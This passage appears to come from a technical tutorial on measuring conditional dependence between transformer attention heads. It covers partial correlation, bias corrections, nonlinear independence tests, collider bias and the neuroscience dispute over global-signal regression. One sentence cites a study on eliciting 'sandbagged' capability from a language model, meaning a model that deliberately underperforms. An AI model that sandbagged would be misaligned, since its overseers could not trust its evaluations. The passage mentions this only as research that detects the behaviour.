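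where Σ(A,C) contains the covariances between the entries of A and those of C. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the overall spread of a cloud of points, and takes the place of the variance in the entropy formula. The CMI becomes

I(A;B|C) = ½ ln[ det Σ(A|C) · det Σ(B|C) / det Σ(A,B|C) ]

where Σ(A,B|C) is the covariance matrix of all p + q residuals together. With one dimension each, it reduces to the earlier formula. In the example, the top line is 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.1836 and the bottom is 0.1836 − 0.14² = 0.164. Half the logarithm of their ratio is again 0.056.

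An equivalent calculation applies the canonical correlation analysis from section 2 to the residuals. After the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums, the analyst finds the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller component has no dimensions left. If these correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then

I(A;B|C) = −½ Σᵢ ln(1 − ρᵢ²)

This form shows whether the remaining dependence lies in one strong direction or in many weak ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* uses the sum to measure the dependence between pairs of heads over 400 exam questions, without removing a hub. Regressing the hub out of both heads first would turn the sum into the conditional measure.

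Applying an invertible linear transformation to A, such as a rotation or rescaling, does not change the information. The analyst can therefore record a head's 64 numbers in any linear coordinate system. But the 768 numbers that the head writes to the residual stream are a poor choice, because they span at most 64 dimensions. Their covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so the formula breaks down.

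Comparing heads also requires keeping the same number of dimensions for each. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) points out that mutual information grows with the number of entries when every pair of entries has the same correlation. A pair of heads with 20 retained dimensions each can therefore look more dependent than a pair with 5 each, even if the individual correlations are no stronger.

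### Fitting the regression

Ordinary least squares works well with a one-dimensional hub and 200 sentences. With a 64-dimensional hub, it would remove the 32% of A's variance calculated in section 2 even if the hub were unrelated to A. An analyst can detect this overfitting by fitting the regression on 160 sentences and predicting A on the other 40. If the hub is unrelated to A, the residuals on those 40 will have on average about 69% more variance than A itself, because the fitted coefficients are noise and subtracting the predictions adds that noise to A.

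The held-out R² is a better guide than the in-sample R² to how much of A the hub predicts. To obtain held-out residuals for every observation, an analyst can divide the documents into five groups, fit the regression on four, calculate residuals on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once.

A common remedy for noisy coefficients is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients and so shrinks them towards zero. This makes predictions more stable, but it also leaves some of the hub in both residuals. If the penalty shrinks the coefficients by a fraction s, the covariance of the residuals becomes

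cov(e(A), e(B)) = ρAB − (1 − s²)·ρAC·ρBC

When C accounts for all of the dependence between A and B and ρAB is 0.56, the partial correlation should be 0, but it is 0.05 with s = 0.2 and 0.24 with s = 0.5. Even 0.05 is about five standard errors from zero with 10,000 independent observations, so in a large sample the remaining correlation will look like a real dependence.

An analyst who wants to claim that C screens off A from B should use as little shrinkage as the data allow, because shrinkage leaves part of the hub in the residuals. Reducing the hub to fewer dimensions has the same problem, since any part the analyst discards also stays in the residuals. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with several penalties to see whether the remaining dependence shrinks as the penalty does.

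### Testing what remains

For single-number signals, Fisher's z-test is the usual choice. It transforms the sample partial correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which is approximately Gaussian, with standard error 1/√(n − k − 3), where k is the number of hub dimensions. In the example, r = 0.327 gives z = 0.339, with a standard error of 1/√196 = 0.071. The result is 4.7 standard errors from zero. Transforming back gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.45 for the partial correlation, or 0.020 to 0.111 nats. With 200 sentences, then, we can be confident that some linear dependence remains, but its size in nats is uncertain by a factor of five.

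The interval matters just as much when the estimate is zero. A sample partial correlation of exactly 0 from 200 sentences is compatible with true values between −0.14 and 0.14, so anyone claiming screening off should state how much dependence the data can rule out.

Regressing out the hub uses one degree of freedom per hub dimension, but software that receives only the residuals does not subtract these. Ding shows that a regression on residuals uses n − L degrees of freedom when the correct number is n − K − L, where K is the number of hub predictors (including the constant) and L is the number of predictors of interest. With a 64-dimensional hub, a one-dimensional A and 200 sentences, the software uses 199 degrees of freedom instead of 134, so the correct standard error is 22% larger than the reported one.

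The dependence between tokens from the same document is a bigger problem. Cliff and colleagues replace n with an effective sample size, which for a long series is approximately

n′ = n / (1 + 2 Σᵤ r₁(u)·r₂(u))

where r₁(u) and r₂(u) are the correlations of e(A) and e(B) with themselves at a distance of u tokens. The relevant correlations are those of the residuals, not of the original signals, so removing a hub that tracks the topic can increase the effective sample size. If neighbouring values of both residuals correlate at 0.8 and the correlation decays geometrically, 100,000 tokens are worth about 22,000. This is twice what the rougher correction in section 2 gave. If either residual has no correlation over distance, the sum is zero and n needs no adjustment.

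Cliff and colleagues tested standard methods on simulated series that were autocorrelated but independent of each other, and found false-positive rates of up to 100%. On brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a chi-squared test for mutual information had a false-positive rate of over 80% instead of the intended 5%. Filtering out the autocorrelation before testing almost never fixed the problem, but tests based on the effective sample size kept the rate at 5%.

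Alternatively, the analyst can treat each document as a cluster and use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any pattern of dependence within a document. Ding proves that the basic version gives the same standard errors for the joint regression and the regression on residuals. It needs a reasonable number of documents and does not correct for the degrees of freedom that a large hub uses up.

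Permutation tests use shuffled data, in which no dependence remains, for comparison instead of a formula. The analyst should shuffle e(A) against e(B), regress C out of the shuffled values again, and recalculate the correlation. Shuffling the raw values of A would be wrong because it also destroys the dependence between A and C. Omitting the second regression makes the test too lenient when the hub is large. With 64 hub dimensions and 200 sentences, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.071 instead of the correct 0.086.

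With text, the analyst should shuffle whole documents to keep the tokens within each in order. If all the documents have the same length, this pairs each token with the token at the same position in another document, so any dependence due to position alone remains in the comparison data.

A permutation test gives a p-value but no confidence interval. To get an interval, the analyst can use block resampling, which means drawing documents at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original, rerunning the whole procedure on that sample, and repeating both steps at least a thousand times. Calculating the raw and conditional values on the same resample gives an interval for the drop from raw to conditional, which Fisher's test does not provide. Tests of many pairs or hubs also need the corrections described in section 2.

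### The upward bias of information estimates

Mutual information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, errors can only push the estimate up. The error is negligible for single numbers but can be very large for vectors. When A and B are independent given C, 2n times the estimated CMI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with pq degrees of freedom, as Cliff and colleagues explain. The mean of that distribution is pq, so the average estimate is about

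pq / (2n)

For two independent 64-dimensional signals, pq is 4,096. With 1,000 observations, the formula gives a bias of 2.05 nats, equal to the mutual information between two scalar variables with a correlation of 0.99. With 50,000 observations, the bias is 0.04 nats, equivalent to a correlation of 0.28. In the one-dimensional example with 200 sentences, the bias is 0.0025 nats.

Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, give a more accurate correction for Gaussian data. The logarithm of the determinant of an m-dimensional sample covariance matrix is off, on average, by

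τ(m) = Σⱼ [ψ((ν − j + 1)/2) − ln(ν/2)], for j from 1 to m

where ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function) and ν is n − 1. Each entropy contains half a log-determinant, so the bias of the mutual information is ½[τ(p) + τ(q) − τ(p + q)]. For the CMI, the formula is the same except that ν is n − 1 − k, because the hub has used up k degrees of freedom. None of this depends on the true covariances, so the bias is the same whether A and B are independent or closely related.

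With 1,000 observations and 64 dimensions per signal, this gives a raw bias of 2.19 nats. The chi-squared test is based on a mean of 2.05 nats and a standard deviation of 0.045. Estimates from unrelated signals are therefore typically about three standard deviations above that mean, so the test will usually indicate a dependence that does not exist.

The correction is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) cites Cai and colleagues but omits the ½ from its printed entropy formula, which would double the correction. The library *THOI* (2025) also applies a digamma correction to Gaussian entropies. An analyst can quickly check any implementation by generating independent Gaussian noise with the same n, p, q and k as the real data, for which the corrected estimates should average zero.

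Using fewer dimensions reduces the bias even more than the correction does. Keeping 10 directions of each component instead of 64 cuts the bias at n = 1,000 from about 2 nats to 0.05. Venkatesh and colleagues reduced recordings from the visual cortex of mice to the top ten principal components of each region because their sample size was limited.

The analyst has to correct both the raw and the conditional value before comparing them. Suppose A, B and C have 64 dimensions each, A and B truly share 1 nat, and C accounts for all of it. The average estimates without correction are:

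| | True value | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(A;B), in nats | 1.00 | 3.19 | 1.04 |
| I(A;B\|C), in nats | 0.00 | 2.35 | 0.04 |
| Fall after removing C | 100% | 26% | 96% |

At n = 1,000, a hub that accounts for all of the dependence appears to account for only a quarter of it. Subtracting the residual estimate from the raw estimate cancels most of the bias and gives 0.84 nats, compared with a true difference of 1 nat. The percentage is much further off because it divides this difference by the raw estimate, which contains the full bias.

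Correcting only one of the two values is worse. Correcting only the raw value makes removing the hub seem to raise the information from 1.00 to 2.35 nats. Correcting only the conditional value makes removing it seem to lower the information by 3.19 nats, more than three times what A and B actually share.

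## What linear residuals miss, and nonlinear alternatives

The regressions in section 3 remove only what a linear function of the hub can predict. This is enough for jointly Gaussian variables but not in general, as noted in section 1. Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004) conclude in *Partial Correlation and Conditional Correlation as Measures of Conditional Independence* that zero partial correlation has no close ties to conditional independence except in the Gaussian case. Two small examples show how much the two conditions can differ.

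### The squared example: a direct link that does not exist

Suppose C is standard normal, and A and B each equal C² plus independent noise of variance 1. Given C, only the noise varies, so A and B are conditionally independent and their CMI is zero.

Linear regression finds nothing to remove, because the covariance of C² with C is E[C³], which is zero: positive and negative values of C cancel. The best straight line is flat, and the regression residuals are just A and B minus their averages. C² has variance 2, so

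ρ(AB·C) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

The raw correlation is also 0.67, so an analyst would conclude that the hub accounts for none of the dependence, although it accounts for all of it. For a correlation of 0.67, the Gaussian formula gives 0.29 nats of remaining information, and more data only narrows the confidence interval around this incorrect estimate.

The error is harder to notice when the regression removes some of the dependence. If C has a mean of 2 instead of 0, the curve slopes upwards over most of the data. The raw correlation is then 0.95, and regressing out C lowers it to 0.67. The dependence falls by 74%, from 1.14 to 0.29 nats. This looks like a hub that accounts for most of the dependence and a direct link that accounts for the rest.

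Converting the data to ranks does not help here, since ranks only straighten relationships that always rise or always fall. Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, warned that rank-based partial correlations need not approach zero when A and B are independent given C. This can happen even with Gaussian data. If A and B each correlate at 0.8 with C and are otherwise unrelated, the partial correlation approaches 0.14 with Kendall's tau and 0.01 with Spearman's rho. Replacing each rank with the matching Gaussian quantile avoids this problem if the data are a monotonic distortion of Gaussian variables.

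### The product example: a dependence that linear residuals miss

Now let A and C be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B = A·C. When C is +1, B equals A, and when C is −1, B equals −A. Anyone who knows C can therefore work out B from A, and I(A;B|C) is one bit, the most that two-valued variables can share. But every covariance is zero:

cov(A,B) = E[A²C] = E[C] = 0

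cov(B,C) = E[AC²] = E[A] = 0

The partial correlation is therefore zero too. A and B correlate at +1 in half of the data and at −1 in the other half, and the two halves cancel. (A and B are also independent before conditioning, which makes this a case of synergy, a subject for section 5.)

The cancellation happens because C reverses the sign of the relationship. If C were instead a gate that is either closed (0) or open (1), the partial correlation would be 0.71. Linear methods can usually detect a dependency when a gate only weakens the signal.

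### Where these problems arise in a transformer

An attention head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from the other. It turns the scores into positive weights and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. If A affects the query of head B and C affects the key, the score contains the product of A and C. The sign of C then determines whether a larger A raises or lowers B's attention to the token that supplies the key, as in the product example. If A supplies the value and C affects only the weight, C can change the size of A's contribution but not its sign, so the partial correlation will normally reveal the link between A and B.

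MLP blocks are nonlinear, and many use an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero or close to it. Suppose A and B each equal max(0, C) plus independent noise of variance 0.1. Their raw correlation is 0.77, and their partial correlation given C is still 0.48, even though C accounts for all of the dependence between them.

The analyst's choice of signal can also introduce nonlinearity. If a head writes C times a fixed vector of length 1, the squared length of its output is C². An analyst who records squared lengths for A and B but a signed projection for the hub can therefore reproduce the squared example in a network where every relationship is linear. Recording all three components in the same way avoids this.

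Sparse-autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, so their distributions are far from Gaussian. Suppose C is active on 5% of tokens, with exponentially distributed strength of mean 1. A and B each rise by 1 whenever C is active, regardless of its strength, and each has independent noise of variance 0.01. The raw correlation between A and B is 0.83, and it is still 0.71 after linearly regressing out C, because the linear fit predicts a larger rise when C is stronger. Adding a 0/1 indicator for whether C is active to the regression removes the spurious correlation. Section 7 describes the Ising model, a dedicated method for features recorded only as on or off.

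### Nonlinear regression and the generalised covariance measure

The most direct remedy is to keep the procedure from section 3 but replace the straight line with a flexible regression, such as boosted decision trees. Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, developed this into a test. Let f(C) and g(C) be the fitted predictions of A and B. For each observation, multiply the two residuals:

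R = (A − f(C)) · (B − g(C))

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) is then

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R)

If A and B are independent given C and the regressions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the squared example, a good regression recovers C² and leaves only noise, so T is close to zero.

The GCM divides by the standard deviation of the products of the residuals, whereas an ordinary partial correlation divides by the product of their standard deviations. This matters when the hub, C, affects how widely A and B vary. Shah and Peters give the example of A and B each equal to C times its own independent noise. The residuals are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large when C is far from zero. The usual test then underestimates the standard error by a factor of √3, which raises its false-positive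 rate from 5% to about 26% in large samples. The GCM accounts for the extra spread. Testing the residuals for full independence would be a mistake here because their sizes are related through C, so with enough data the test would detect a dependence that C fully explains.

The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is a fairly slow rate. With a one-dimensional hub, any relationship with a bounded slope meets this condition. With a d-dimensional hub, at least one of the two relationships needs roughly d/2 well-behaved derivatives. For a 64-dimensional head output that means 32, which nobody could check, so in practice the analyst has to make a simpler assumption, such as that only a few directions of the hub matter.

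When A and B are vectors, the test calculates T for every pair of coordinates and takes the largest absolute value. For two 64-dimensional heads that is 4,096 pairs, and the threshold has to rise accordingly.

The GCM still misses the dependence in the product example because it measures the covariance of A and B given C, averaged over C, and that average is zero. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) discusses a weighted version that multiplies each R by a function of the hub C. With C as the weight, the average in the product example is 1. The right weight is normally unknown, but an analyst can use part of the data to learn to predict the sign of R from C, then use the predicted sign as the weight when testing the rest.

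### Kernel tests

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. Using one amounts to comparing a very large number of nonlinear functions of the data at once. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced the standard kernel test, which regresses the hub out of the kernel representations of A and B, then checks whether observations with similar residuals for A also tend to have similar residuals for B. With a suitable kernel, the quantity it estimates is zero only if A and B are independent given C, so the test can in principle find the dependence in the product example. He et al. show that the GCM is almost a special case of this test with the simplest possible kernels.

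The test compares every observation with every other, and its running time grows as n³, where n is the number of observations. A test on 10,000 prompts therefore takes 1,000 times as long as a test on 1,000. For 100,000 tokens, a single matrix of similarities would fill 80 gigabytes. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes approximations based on random features, whose running time grows roughly in proportion to n.

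Kernel tests also depend on a lengthscale, the distance at which two hub values stop counting as similar. He et al. simulated a case in which the correlation between A and B changes sign smoothly as C varies. If the lengthscale is too long, the positive and negative correlations cancel, and if it is too short, too few observations remain in each region. Choosing the lengthscale that gives the strongest signal on training data helps detect real dependence. But when they fitted the regressions to only 200 observations, this method tended to select lengthscales at which false positives were common. With 1,000 observations, the false-positive rate stayed under control.

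### Nearest-neighbour estimates of CMI

The methods so far test whether any dependence remains. To estimate how much remains, in nats, without assuming Gaussian data, an analyst can count neighbours. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, takes these steps for each observation:

1. Find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, taking A, B and C together.
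2. Count the observations within that distance on C alone (n_C), on A and C (n_AC), and on B and C (n_BC).
3. Calculate ψ(k) + ψ(n_C) − ψ(n_AC) − ψ(n_BC), where ψ is the digamma function from section 3, which is close to a logarithm for large counts.

The estimated CMI is the average contribution over all observations. Suppose 100 observations have a hub value close to that of a given observation, and of those, 20 are also close on A and 20 are close on B. If A and B were independent given C, about 4 of the 100 would be close on both. If 10 actually are, the given observation contributes about ln(10/4), or 0.92 nats.

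The method assumes that the probability density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. A larger k makes the neighbourhoods wider, so the assumption is less accurate but the estimate is more stable. Runge suggests setting k to 10% to 20% of the sample size for testing. In an earlier paper on mediation, Runge recommends a smaller k for estimating the size of the CMI.

No formula exists for how the estimate varies by chance, so the test compares it with estimates from shuffled data. The shuffle swaps values of A only between observations with similar values of the hub C, typically among the 5 to 10 nearest. Shuffling across the whole sample would also break the link between A and C and cause false positives. The test requires roughly independent observations, such as one token per document.

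In Runge's simulations with one- and eight-dimensional hubs, this test kept closer to its intended error rate than kernel tests did in samples of fewer than 1,000 observations. It works less well with large hubs. In 64 dimensions, most observations are about equally far from one another, so even the nearest neighbours are not very near, and the analyst has to reduce the hub to a few directions first.

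### Learned tests

Neural networks can also estimate the CMI. *Nearest-Neighbor Sampling Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2023) uses the identity

I(A;B|C) = I(A;B,C) − I(A;C)

and estimates each term by training a classifier to distinguish real combinations of values from artificially mixed ones. The easier they are to distinguish, the higher the mutual information. The subtraction is risky when the hub explains most of A. If A shares 3 nats with C and only 0.05 more with B, an error of 2% in one term is larger than the quantity of interest.

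Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, trained a transformer that takes in an entire dataset and outputs a score for conditional dependence. They trained it on synthetic datasets for which they knew the right answer, and set the threshold using its scores on the conditionally independent ones. After training, each test takes almost no time. However, the error rate is only known for data like the training data, and attention head activations may be quite different.

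| Method | Main assumption | What it can miss | Running time | Hubs with many dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Linear relationships, Gaussian data | Curves and sign reversals | Very short | Works well with enough data |
| GCM | The regressions predict A and B well from C | Dependence that averages to zero over C | That of the regressions | As good as the regressions |
| Kernel test | Smooth relationships, a suitable lengthscale | Little in principle | Grows with n³, or about n with random features | Moderate; false positives if regressions are poor |
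| Nearest-neighbour CMI | Density roughly constant nearby | Little in principle | Usually grows more slowly than n², but needs many shuffles | Poor |
| Learned test | Real data resemble the training data | Hard to know | Long training | Little evidence so far |

### The Shah–Peters theorem

All these methods make assumptions about how the hub C is related to A and B. Shah and Peters proved that this is unavoidable when C is continuous. For any sample size and any error rate α, such as 5%, suppose a test wrongly reports dependence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which A and B are independent given C. Then it also reports dependence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given C, so it is no more useful than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random with probability α.

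More data does not help, and neither does limiting the variables to a fixed range. Testing ordinary independence avoids this problem because shuffling A against B gives a valid test for any distribution. If C takes only a few values, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test on the samples at each value of C.

The proof works by hiding A inside C. Suppose a test detects some conditional dependence between A and B given C. We can truncate the binary expansion of each value of A and append the remaining digits to the far end of the binary expansion of C. This barely changes C, so the test still reports dependence. But C now contains the truncated value of A, so B provides no further information about it once C is known, and the report is a false positive. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.

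He and colleagues give an example where A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus standard normal noise. A and B correlate at 0.89, and C accounts for all of this correlation, but no ordinary regression on C would reveal that.

Activations have far fewer than thirty decimal digits, and the theorem does not strictly apply to numbers of limited precision. More realistically, a hub might carry the shared signal in a very low-variance direction that later components amplify. An analyst who keeps only the hub's largest principal directions would discard that signal and then find an apparently direct link between A and B.

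A significant result therefore has two possible explanations. Either A and B depend on each other given C, or C affects them in a way the method failed to capture. The analyst has to use knowledge of the network to argue against the second explanation.

The standard reply to the theorem is that nobody needs a test that works for every distribution. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, assume that the distributions of A and B change smoothly as C changes. This rules out hidden digits and makes it possible to detect dependence again. They build tests that sort the values of C into bins, and prove how far a distribution must be from conditional independence for any test to detect the difference under these assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar assumption to justify shuffling A among observations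 with similar values of C.

He et al. argue that such contrived distributions do not explain why tests often fail on real data. They prove that a valid and useful kernel test exists if the true averages of A and B given C are known in their kernel representation, so the difficulty lies in estimating those averages. In one of their simulations with a multidimensional hub, regression errors produced a false-positive rate of 21% when the same hub coordinates determined both the averages and the dependence, and 10% when separate coordinates determined each.

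Larger samples therefore increase the risk of false positives unless the regressions improve too. As with the ridge penalty in section 3, a small correlation left by an imperfect fit will look like a real dependence once the sample is large enough.

### Checking whether linear residuals are enough

Plotting e(A) and e(B) against the hub C takes a few minutes and often shows whether a remaining correlation could come from a nonlinear dependence on the hub. In the squared example, both plots are U-shaped, with an average residual of −1 at C = 0 and +3 at C = ±2. Averaging the residuals within 10 or 20 bins makes such a curve easier to see in noisy data. A curve in only one plot cannot create a false link, because the errors in A and B must vary together to produce a correlation.

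Plotting the product e(A)·e(B) against C can reveal a dependence that the product's average hides. In the product example, e(A)·e(B) is +1 when C is +1 and −1 when C is −1, although its average is zero. Plotting the squared residuals against C shows whether their spread changes with the hub. If it does, the GCM's standard error is safer than the usual one. For a hub with many dimensions, the analyst can make these plots against each of its main principal directions.

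The next step is to add nonlinear terms to the regression. In the squared example, including C² lowers the partial correlation from 0.67 to zero. In the product example, a regression of B on A, C and A·C explains all of B. Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, note that psychologists already use models with such product terms to study how one symptom alters the link between two others. For a 64-dimensional hub, a regression on the coordinates and all their squares and products has 2,144 predictors, which is too many for a small sample. Using five principal directions instead reduces the number to 20.

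The last check is to run a linear and a nonlinear method on the same data. Hourican and colleagues use the agreement between partial correlation and CMI in this way. In an artificial network with known links, partial correlation missed a link that rose and fell, while the CMI for that link was 0.19 bits. The pattern of disagreement is informative:

- If the partial correlation is large but the GCM is close to zero, the hub probably has a curved effect on both components, and the apparent direct link should be dropped.
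- If both are close to zero but the nearest-neighbour CMI is clearly above its shuffled values, A and B probably have a relationship that changes sign with the hub, or one that affects their spread.
- If all three agree, the linear result is the one to report, since it is the most precise and the easiest for others to reproduce.

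## When conditioning creates dependence

The errors in section 4 came from regressions that failed to capture how the hub affects A and B. But even a perfect regression on unlimited data can create a dependence. If A and B both influence the hub, conditioning on it makes them dependent, even if they were independent before. This is the explaining-away effect described in section 1. It is a particular risk in transformers because every component adds its output to a common sum, and that sum is an obvious variable to regress out.

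### Two classic examples

The statistician Joseph Berkson described the effect in 1946, using hospital records. Two diseases can be unrelated in the population but correlated among hospital patients, because either disease can put a person in hospital. Suppose each disease independently affects 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Out of 1,000 people, it admits 190: 10 with both diseases and 90 with each disease alone. The second disease affects 10% of the 100 patients who have the first, but all of the 90 who don't, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. The diseases have a correlation of 0 in the population and −0.9 in the hospital.

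Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning made another example famous, in which either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. If the alarm rings, a burglary is more likely to have happened. If the radio then reports an earthquake, a burglary becomes less likely again, because the earthquake is enough to explain the alarm.

Partial correlation has the same weakness. It can produce spurious connections between brain regions through explaining away, where plain correlation would not (*Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity*).

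### The arithmetic of a collider

Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let C = A + B + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. C has variance 3, so A and B each correlate with it at 1/√3 = 0.577. The formula from section 3 gives

ρ(AB·C) = (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

and a CMI of −½ ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.14 nats, although A and B share no information at all before conditioning.

Writing out the regression residuals shows where this comes from. The best prediction of either A or B from C is C/3, so

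e(A) = A − C/3 = (2A − B − N)/3

e(B) = B − C/3 = (2B − A − N)/3

Subtracting C/3 from both A and B also subtracts a third of B from A and a third of A from B. With 200 independent prompts, the resulting correlation would be more than seven standard errors from zero under Fisher's test.

If N has variance v instead of 1, the partial correlation is −1/(1 + v), which reaches −1 when A and B determine C exactly (v = 0). The sign depends on how A and B affect C. If C is A − B + N and v = 1, the partial correlation is +0.5.

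Conditioning on a descendant of C, meaning anything that C influences, has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose D equals C plus further independent noise of variance w. D is then A + B plus noise of variance 1 + w, and the partial correlation given D is −1/(2 + w):

| Variable regressed out | Partial correlation | CMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| C | −0.50 | 0.144 |
| C plus noise of variance 1 | −0.33 | 0.059 |
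| C plus noise of variance 3 | −0.20 | 0.020 |

An analyst can therefore create a dependence without recording the collider itself. In a transformer, a component's descendants can include every later component and the model's final prediction.

### The residual stream as a collider

Regressing a later state of the residual stream out of two heads that helped to write it means conditioning on a collider.

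Suppose m heads write independent signals of equal variance along the same direction, and nothing else writes there. The partial correlation between any two signals, given the sum of all m, is −1/(m − 1), because the other m − 2 act as noise. That is −0.5 for three heads, −0.09 for 12 and −0.007 for 144. The effect is negligible when many components share a direction, but large when two or three dominate it, as a few name movers might for the directions that encode names.

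The effect also depends on how much the two heads' write directions overlap. If these directions have cosine c and the rest of the stream adds noise of variance v in every direction, regressing out the whole stream vector gives a partial correlation of −c/(1 + v). Heads that write in perpendicular directions therefore acquire no dependence in this case. Real streams vary much more in some directions than in others, so conditioning can create dependence even between heads that write in perpendicular directions.

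If A and B are already correlated, the collider is harder to recognise. When they correlate at r and C is again A + B + N, the partial correlation is

ρ(AB·C) = (r² + r − 1) / (2 − r²)

In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads both feed the S-inhibition heads. Suppose a duplicate-token head and an induction head had unit-variance signals that correlated at 0.62, and an S-inhibition head added them with unit noise. Regressing out the S-inhibition head would then leave no correlation between them. The S-inhibition head would look like a perfect hub, although it comes after the other two and cannot be the reason they vary together.

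### What layer order settles

An analyst should therefore not condition on anything the network computes after both A and B. This excludes later components, the model's output, and the residual stream after either of two heads in the same layer has written to it. To remove the common input of two such heads, the analyst should condition on the residual stream as it enters their layer.

If head A is in an earlier layer than head B, the safe choice is to condition on the residual stream entering A's layer. The stream entering B's layer already contains A's output. Across all token positions, it also fully determines B's output, so a perfect regression on it would leave no variation in B to study.

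Following the rule ensures that the hub is not a common effect of A and B, but it does not rule out three other ways of creating dependence.

A hub C between A and B can be a collider for A and some unmeasured component U that also affects B (A→C←U→B). Suppose A and U are independent with unit variance, C is A + U plus noise, and B is U plus noise, where the noise terms are independent and have unit variance. Then A and B are independent, but their partial correlation given C is −0.32. This arrangement is probably common in transformers, since the residual stream can carry U's output to both C and B.

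Conditioning on a hub C can create a dependence between A and B even when C comes before both. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the causal diagram. It occurs when one hidden cause drives A and C and another, unrelated to the first, drives B and C. These causes could be two properties of the prompt. If the hidden causes have unit variance, and A, B and C are each the sum of their causes plus independent unit-variance noise, the partial correlation between A and B given C is −0.2.

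Finally, the analyst may condition on a collider when choosing the sample, as in Berkson's hospital example. Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, but whether an answer is correct depends on many components. Suppose A and B are independent standard normal variables and the model answers correctly whenever A + B is positive. Among the correct answers, which are half of the total, A and B have a correlation of −0.47. If the threshold is lowered so that 99.3% of answers are correct, as GPT-2 Small's were on the indirect-object task, the correlation is only −0.02. The analyst can avoid the problem by keeping the wrong answers in the sample.

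### The dispute over global-signal regression

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem since 2009. Functional MRI records a signal at thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect the signal in all of them. To remove these influences, many researchers average the signal over the whole brain and regress this average, the global signal, out of every voxel. But each voxel contributes to the average, so the global signal is a collider by construction.

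Murphy, Birn and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that global signal regression forces some relationships to become negative. Let Sᵢ be the signal of voxel i with its mean removed, g the average of all N signals, and βᵢ the slope from regressing Sᵢ on g. The residual is xᵢ = Sᵢ − βᵢg.

1. The slopes average exactly 1, because the average of the signals is g, and regressing g on itself gives a slope of 1.
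2. The residuals therefore sum to zero at every moment, since Σxᵢ = N·g − N·g.
3. Multiplying that sum by x₁ and averaging over time shows that the covariances of x₁ with all the other residuals add up to −var(x₁).

Unless x₁ is constant, at least one of those covariances must be negative, regardless of brain activity. With only two signals, the residuals always correlate at exactly −1, as they did in all 1,000 of the researchers' simulations. With three, the first signal's correlations with the other two summed to −1.02 on average, close to the −1 expected if each equals −1/(m − 1) = −0.5.

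Murphy and colleagues also state that the correlations themselves must sum to zero or less. This does not follow when the residuals have different variances. For example, residuals of s, 0.1s, 0.1s and −1.2s sum to zero, but the first correlates with the others at +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1. Some correlations must still be negative, but their sum can be positive.

The proof cast doubt on the prominent finding that the resting brain contains two large networks, one becoming more active as the other becomes less so. Murphy and colleagues scanned 12 resting adults and correlated every voxel with a region in one of the networks. Before global-signal regression, no more than 0.59% of any person's voxels had a correlation below −0.35. Afterwards, an average of 5.1% of each person's voxels did.

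In a second experiment, eight adults watched a flashing pattern and held their breath at set times. Breath-holding changes the signal throughout the brain. If global-signal regression removed only the effect of breathing, the resulting maps should have looked alike whatever the timing of the breath-holds. The visual cortex remained the most positively correlated area, but the negatively correlated areas moved when the timing changed.

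Michael Fox and colleagues defended the method in another 2009 paper. Fox and Kevin Murphy later reviewed the evidence together in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (Murphy and Fox, 2017). They report that Fox's team reproduced the mathematical result but found features of the opposed networks that the result could not explain. The algebra requires some negative values, but it does not determine where in the brain they appear or whether they appear in the same places in different people. The regression also made the correlations match the brain's anatomical wiring more closely.

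Later evidence was mixed. Some studies found opposed networks without global-signal regression. In awake rats, two brain regions were negatively correlated with or without the regression, while in anaesthetised rats they were not in either case. But when the average included the soft tissue around the eyes, the eye sockets became negatively correlated with the brain. Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface also did not confirm some of the negative correlations. Murphy and Fox conclude that the method is neither right nor wrong in itself, and that researchers should interpret results in light of the processing used.

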